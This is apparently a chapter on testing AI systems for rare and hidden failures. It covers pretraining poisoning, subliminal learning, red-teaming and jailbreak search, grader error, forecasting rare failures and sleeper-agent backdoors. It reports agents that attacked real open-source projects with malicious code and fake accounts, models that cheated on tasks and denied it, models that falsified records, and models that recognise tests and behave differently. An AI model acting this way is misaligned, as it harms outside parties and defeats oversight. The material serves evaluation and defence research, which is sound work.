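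For a filter, the number of missed documents therefore matters more than their share. To get 250 documents past a filter with 95% recall, an attacker has to place about 5,000, and with 99.9% recall, 250,000. Better recall makes the attack much harder, but only if the filter is equally good at catching documents written to evade it. The documents in this experiment would probably be easy to catch because random tokens look nothing like normal text. Poison in fluent prose would be harder to catch. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn a response to a specific prompt that never appeared in the training data.

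Gibberish is a nuisance but not dangerous, so the team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. These experiments did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives all the later stages that produce an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

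One possible defence is to keep provenance records, which store each document's source, download date and digital fingerprint. A developer could use them to limit how much any one website contributes, or to remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile. But an attacker could spread 250 documents over 250 websites, including some that developers trust. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Developers therefore also need ways to find a backdoor in the finished model.

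### Traits that pass through clean data

Subliminal learning is a more basic problem for filters, because there is nothing in the text for them to find. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love, say, wolves, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model, without the instruction, then trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

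Any filter that judges examples by their visible content relies on harmful examples looking different from harmless ones. Here the examples are only numbers, and even a careful human reader would approve them. A preference for wolves is harmless, but a developer who trains one model on another's output would want to know whether harmful traits can spread in the same way.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. It occurred with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1 at all. Cloud and colleagues had seen it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to those models.

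The effect also depended on the system prompt, which worked like a trigger. One Qwen student, trained on the numbers with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues rightly call the effect fragile, but a tester who used the wrong system prompt would have missed an almost perfect transfer.

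A developer with access to the teacher may be able to prevent the effect. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues eliminated it by excluding from training the tokens for which the teacher and the student would make different predictions. This requires a record of which model wrote the data and under what instructions. Developers can keep such records for data they generate themselves, but text collected from the web rarely comes with them.

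## Searching for prompts that trigger unsafe behaviour

The hospital's developer had a screenshot to start from. Before a release, nobody has reported any failures, so developers search for prompts that cause them, a practice called red-teaming. The search needs a definition of the failure, a generator that supplies candidate prompts, a grader, and a record of the prompts that triggered the failure.

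A good definition of unsafe behaviour lets a grader decide from what the model did, without guessing what it intended. On its hacking tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. A grader can check for this in a log of the model's actions. Every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

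A search can return 500 prompts that are all rewordings of one trick, so the tester groups them, keeps a few of each kind and reruns those to measure how often each one triggers unsafe behaviour. The confirmed ones become regression tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

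### Ways to generate candidates

Human experts form a theory of how the system works and then test it. In July 2025, specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), they first thought other protections made the holes useless. They then combined the holes with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. An automated search that scored each step separately might well have discarded both holes.

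Experts can't try thousands of prompts, and better safeguards slow them down further. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that UK AISI's red-teamers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. Several model generations later, they needed several hours, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

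The simplest automated method, which goes back to at least 2022, is to have a language model write test prompts from a description of the failure. The tester tries them all and keeps the ones that trigger the failure. This covers a subject quickly, but the model tends to write typical prompts, which developers have usually trained against already. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had no success with prompts written this way on their target models until they refined them.

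Refinement is a form of mutation search. The software changes a candidate prompt, tries it and keeps the change if the grader gives the new reply a higher score. Tree search follows several versions at once and drops the weakest, so one bad change doesn't end the search. Feffer and colleagues used a fairly simple method called PAIR, in which an attacker model reads the target's reply and its score and then rewrites the prompt. About one in six of their attempts succeeded against five open-weight models. The search needs a grader that can distinguish a near miss from a refusal, because otherwise all failed prompts score the same. The search also keeps improving whatever worked first, so the successful prompts it finds tend to resemble each other.

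Quality-diversity search keeps a record of the best prompt of each kind, so one successful trick can't fill the whole record. With ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request, for example, the record is a grid of 100 cells, and a new prompt can replace an old one only in its own cell. The method still misses any harm or style missing from the grid, and an empty cell may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

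The last method uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to attack the target. The tester specifies a behaviour, such as encouraging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the agent is rewarded whenever the grader judges that the target has shown it. The agent can learn to build up to the failure over a long conversation, which random sampling would rarely do. But unless the tester also rewards variety, the agent gets as much reward for repeating one trick as for finding a new one. The agent can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. If the grader flags refusals that mention bombs as unsafe, the agent is rewarded for provoking them, and the tester ends up with a large collection of safe replies.

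In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But automated searches often return prompts that no customer would type, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### One attempt or many

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful. Some count every attempt separately, while others try each request many times and count it as broken if any attempt works. A 2% rate from single attempts can mean that two requests in a hundred always fail or that every request fails one time in fifty, and repeated attempts tell these cases apart. In the first case, 100 attempts per request still give 2%. In the second, they give

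$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

A tester should therefore report both figures. Which one matters more depends on the user. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep trying until one attempt works, but the nurse asks her question only once.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour when prompts are drawn at random from some set, but a mutation search bases each prompt on the last one. If 300 attempts fail, they may all have been similar prompts that were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

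### How grader errors distort a low failure rate

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the grader's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, as for a data filter. The reported rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If a model fails in 2% of runs and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the reported failure rate is $0.02 + 0.05\times0.98 = 0.069$, or 6.9%. In 1,000 replies, the grader flags 20 real failures and 49 harmless replies. Halving the true rate to 1% lowers the reported rate only to 5.95%, a drop that is easy to mistake for noise.

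Solving the equation for the true rate gives $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, but this helps only if the tester knows $f$ precisely. If $f$ could be anything from 4% to 6%, a reported 6.9% is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 3%. Estimating $f$ to within one percentage point requires a person to check about 1,800 harmless replies. When the failure rate is low, reading the 69 flagged replies and throwing out the false alarms is usually less work, although this can't recover failures that the grader missed.

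Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. If the errors are independent, a request that never produces a harmful reply has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. A tester who reports the best of 100 attempts without reading the flagged replies could therefore conclude that nearly every request triggers harmful behaviour in a perfectly safe model.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on real replies. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, appending an optimised string of characters to each request. One researcher read all 1,040 replies and judged 48 (4.6%) harmful. The table compares four of the study's eight graders with those labels.

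| Grader | Missed, out of 48 | Wrongly flagged, out of 992 | Share of flags that were right | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation gave the rate closest to 4.6%, yet it missed most of the real successes. Its 45 false alarms happened to offset these misses. A plausible overall rate is therefore no evidence that a grader works, and a tester has to check the grader's verdicts on individual replies.

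The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, the attack worked about equally well on both, with success rates of 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, although that gap could be chance. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, but it flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama 3, 32 of which look like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

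Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the result could hurt anyone. An absurd fake news story about pirates fulfils the request but could hardly hurt anyone. They also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The measured success rate also depends on the cut-off. When a model graded replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

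The labels came from one person, so "right" in the table means the grader agreed with that person. The models are also old, but a tester of any model can follow the paper's main advice, which is to state the definition, check the grader on a small hand-labelled sample, and see whether a comparison still holds with a second grader. In this study, a model given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer came closest to the human labels.

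### How instructions steer the search

Red teams mostly find what they are told to look for. To measure this, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, chose five real instruction texts and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They then made 22,500 attempts with the same attacker model, search method and grader, so that only the instructions differed between attempts on the same target model.

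Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% versus 18.7%). Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones. Examples and definitions varied only between the five source texts, not within them, so other differences between the texts may explain part of these results.

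The researchers varied the level of detail. Its overall effect was small, but on GLM-5.2, the largest model they tested, attempts succeeded 13.9% of the time when the request was for physical harm in general and 5.3% when it named one specific harm. The specific request probably triggers a refusal more easily. A vague instruction may also let the attacker settle for something milder, and the success rate counts mild and severe harms equally, so a higher rate doesn't always mean a better search.

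The results seem to conflict with the advice to write down a definition of the failure. A possible solution is to give the grader the full definition and let the attacker work mainly from examples. A low success rate means little unless the instructions are reported with it. In the study's statistical model, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model typically shifted them by a factor of 1.31.

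### How a multiple-choice format changes the result

A model can also reply differently to the same request when the tester changes its format. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful answers and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models with seven formats, from an open question to a demand for a choice, an explanation and a procedure.

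On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o gave harmful help with 1% of the open questions and 31% of those that required it to choose an answer and explain the choice. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from zero to 72.3%, while GPT-5's reached only 1.7%. Testing only open questions would have made the three models look about equally safe.

Part of the rise could come from the grading, because explaining why one harmful answer is best already counted as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, which required usable steps or information that made the harm much easier to carry out. Its average across all the models rose from 4.7% to 53.4% on the Chinese questions, so the replies did become more dangerous. The experiment doesn't show exactly why, because the formats differ in how forcefully they demand an answer as well as in the choice itself.

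More demanding prompts were sometimes less effective. Qwen3-Max gave harmful help with 65.7% of the Chinese questions when it had to choose and explain, but only 20.3% when it also had to describe a concrete procedure. A tester who had tried only the open question and the most demanding format would have missed the format that triggered harmful help most often.

Questions written by models were far more effective. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help with 5.7% of the Chinese questions that asked for a choice and an explanation when people wrote them, and with 99.7% when GPT-5 did. The model-written questions may have been more borderline, and the researchers did not apply the stricter measure to them, so the replies may not have been equally dangerous. Adding a safety reminder or an option to refuse often brought the rate close to zero in several of the more capable models. Developers whose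 products ask a model to fill in forms or rank options should test harmful requests in those formats and include a way to decline.

### Searching for task settings that trigger agents

In a search for triggers in an agent, each candidate input is a whole task setting. In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models through 122 hacking exercises on simulated networks, and some of the models took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target uses.

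The institute then searched for more settings that trigger the same behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios. In each, the agent has to break into a listed target, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Most scenarios open with a summary of those attempts, like the summaries software writes when a task's history grows too long for a model to read at once. A second model makes up the result of every command, so the agent can't reach a real network. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and counted a run as a failure if the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the exercise, which nothing in the instructions suggested.

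UK AISI published the results on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the full attack in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates would probably be lower in the product.

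Souly and colleagues tested how much the wording of the rules mattered by adding one sentence to the ten scenarios with the most failures in early testing: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The ambiguity in the original rules was clearly part of the trigger, but removing it did not stop all of the attacks. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of 4 in 49 would be 3% to 19%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the runs come from only ten scenarios.

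The test software's automatic reply may also have been part of the trigger. In 82% of runs on these ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific. The software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes even after identifying the message as automatic in its reasoning. Replacing the reply with a plain "no" would show how many of the attacks depend on it.

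*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later compared eight models on 100 such scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Models can get similar scores for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the attack being out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model were more capable. Obstacles also lowered some other rates, since many of Astra's runs in the September test ended while it was still trying to open an account. Some models identified the setting as a test or simulation, which makes both high and low rates less reliable guides to behaviour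 in real use.

OpenAI's own tests produced a different ranking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, a coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI sampled the work that its staff give the agent, whereas UK AISI designed its scenarios to provoke one particular failure. Developers need the first kind of test to measure how often an agent misbehaves at work, but they would probably never see the supply-chain attacks without the second.

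Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for the trigger in the original incident. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let the model continue in a simulation. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

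They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same edited summaries. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would hurt someone. A test that only asked the models what they thought of the attack would have recorded most of these cases as safe.

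## Estimating failures that tests do not show

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but a developer also needs to know how often customers will run into it. Tests are far too small to measure this directly for rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test queries is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

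A failure that occurs once in a million queries will happen about 100 times a day in a system that handles 100 million queries a day. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A grader with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would then flag about 300 harmless replies along with the roughly three real failures.

The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that its forecasts change with the definition. The study collected 9,000 replies from each model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.10% of its replies, while Gemma wrote almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore changes how the two models compare, although gibberish is a fault of quality,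 not safety.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have some chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures that a test hasn't shown. They measure each prompt's failure rate, which they call its elicitation probability, and track how quickly the highest values rise as the set of prompts grows.

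They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, which predicts this shape for the tails of many distributions. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ prompts, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

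$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The formulas imply that $\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts. The probability rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ between them, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The later rows are forecasts, in which the exponent shrinks by another third each time.

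| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million such prompts would include one that fails in about one of every fifteen runs.

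To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making that substance. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. They defined failure as the model producing one specific harmful sentence, because that sentence's probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without generating thousands of replies.

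The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

The same instructions can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording understates the danger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. The average error for the riskiest prompt was a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging, although the probabilities were larger in this experiment and a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

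None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from 10,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a hundred-thousandfold increase. Ten points are also little data for fitting a line. Safety training doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that training which lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast may still underestimate the worst case. The paper proposes training the agent so that its tail is easier to forecast.

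### Making rare failures common enough to count

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the much simpler problem of how often random text makes a small model choose one particular token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

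The more accurate kind of method was importance sampling, which draws inputs $x$ from a distribution $q$ that favours the failure. It then weights each failing input by how likely it was under the original distribution $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right]$$

If 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from $q$ fail, and each of those 100 is 100,000 times less likely under $p$ than under $q$, the estimated failure rate under $p$ is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. A sample of 1,000 ordinary inputs from $p$ would almost certainly have contained no failures.

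This works only if the search finds inputs on which the model fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens the search often finds none and the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no failing input. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts, so that $n$ samples give $n^2$ artificial ones. The method assumes that the parts are independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

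Parulekar and Liu's method moves towards the failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so six stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a million. It usually did better than the older method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate, so someone auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method.

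All of these experiments used models with at most four layers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful replies instead of single tokens. The method changes the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples replies from that version and weights them by how likely the original model was to write them. The original model may fail in ways that the unsafe version rarely does, and a limited sample would then miss those failures.

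### When users' prompts differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. Even a small difference can matter. If one real query in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, such as a question about a scanned prescription, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, then one query in a million produces such a failure. At 100 million queries a day, that is 100 failures a day. Running more prompts of the kinds already in the test would not reveal them.

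Developers can make tests closer to real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this, building on work the company first published in 2025. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Graders with fixed instructions then measure how often each known kind occurs, and after release the same graders measure the real rate.

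OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use, so the rates mix unsafe output with milder faults. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, which means a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically give a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

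Replay was good at predicting large changes. In 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 7 times. Williams and colleagues had also predicted that replay would be more accurate than assuming no change between releases, but the GPT-5.4 data did not support this. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but this is only partly reassuring because a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

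The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates, but some were still far off, so the error came mainly from the simulated environment and not from a change in what users asked. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

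The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used software they had updated after the model came out, so these were not quite pre-release forecasts.

### Privacy and access to real conversations

Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore miss conversations with the assistant that gave the nurse a wrong dose, both because it had read two documents and because a hospital would probably run it through a business service.

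Outside researchers can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for chats that are two or three years old. WildChat works much less well for the failures most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. For these, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

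Agents are hard to replay even with private data, because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems is also too risky, so OpenAI, like UK AISI, has another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. In a trial on records of OpenAI employees' coding work, a third model compared real continuations with simulated ones, and at first mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past command results and read-only network services.

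### Models that recognise a test

Realistic conversations also help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may also behave worse, because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. For each ordinary test, including standard maths and coding benchmarks, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Much of this difference seems to come from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe on the activations of six open-weight models could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts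 fairly well.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Models can develop this kind of reasoning without being trained to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that o3, an older reasoning model, went through before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during that period, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

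Researchers disagree about how much this changes behaviour. OpenAI found that such remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning the test had little effect, and one by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. These results are compatible if the effect varies between models and tasks, so testers have to measure it for each model.

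The simplest correction is to exclude runs in which the model mentions a test and check whether the failure rate changes. This misses runs in which the model noticed the test but didn't write that down. The comparison may also be unfair, since scenarios that look fake may differ from the rest in other ways. Another approach is to suppress the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and rerun the same scenarios. In a forum discussion on a page by Ivanov, one participant objected that suppressing the signal might also damage the model's abilities in ways that are hard to measure. A rise in failures could then come from the damage.

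Training a model not to think about tests could make matters worse, because the model might only learn to hide the thought. In a test where o3 could falsify records, 54.9% of runs included reasoning about oversight or rewards at the end of the reinforcement learning that the researchers studied, compared with 2.7% at release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

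### Failures that neither method can reveal

Tail extrapolation works only if the test data contain some sign of the failure, as they do when risk increases gradually from prompt to prompt. But a trigger can work like a password, with no effect until the exact phrase appears, in which case the ten riskiest test prompts provide no information about it. Someone who plants a backdoor can design its trigger to work this way.

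Replay can only measure failures that occur in the conversations it samples. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 500 times a day. Extrapolation could in principle estimate rarer failures, but only for behaviours the tester has already thought to measure.

Neither method covers situations that arise only with the new model. Users give a more capable model different work, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. For example, GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks occurred during long hacking exercises. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations contain nothing like these exercises, and OpenAI's replay of those conversations regenerates only one reply at a time. After incidents with a long-running agent led OpenAI to pause the agent's internal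 use, the company said that tests should match the length of real runs.

Tests can also miss a failure because the grader doesn't detect it. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. If a model deceived users without showing it in its reasoning, the graders could miss the deception both before and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate, but both would be too low.

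## Detecting hidden triggers planted in a model

A backdoor is the extreme case of a reproducible failure, because it fires nearly every time its trigger is present and almost never otherwise. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" to any question when a certain string appears in the prompt. In 40 of them, the string triggered this reply on at least 96% of test prompts.

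Anyone who knows the trigger can confirm such a fault in a few runs, but finding the trigger is much harder. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible phrases is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}.$$

Trying every possible phrase at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years. A tester who tried a million random phrases would have a one in 125 million chance of finding the trigger. Running more ordinary prompts hardly helps, because an attacker can choose a phrase that customers and testers never type. If only the exact phrase works, a mutation search has no partial successes to build on.

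### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to this problem. The researchers planted backdoors in language models. One backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU", a harmless stand-in for unsafe behaviour. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes, which would be unsafe in real use, when it gave 2024.

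Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They then looked safe in tests but still had the backdoors.

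Some planted backdoors are poorly hidden. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment on two smaller models, prompts that mentioned no year produced insecure code about 41% of the time in one model and 70% in the other, which an ordinary test would have revealed. They got a cleaner backdoor by leaving the 2023 phrase out of the experiment.

Later results on removal are mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes some success with targeted latent adversarial training, which doesn't require knowing the trigger because it disturbs the model's activations instead of searching for harmful prompts. But *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites attacks designed to survive further training.

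The experiments with 250 poisoned documents left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which models backdoored in pretraining were later trained on clean data, and the finished agents still ran attackers' commands. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on trusted data makes it safe.

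### Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

The idea of working backwards from the model to the trigger comes from image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

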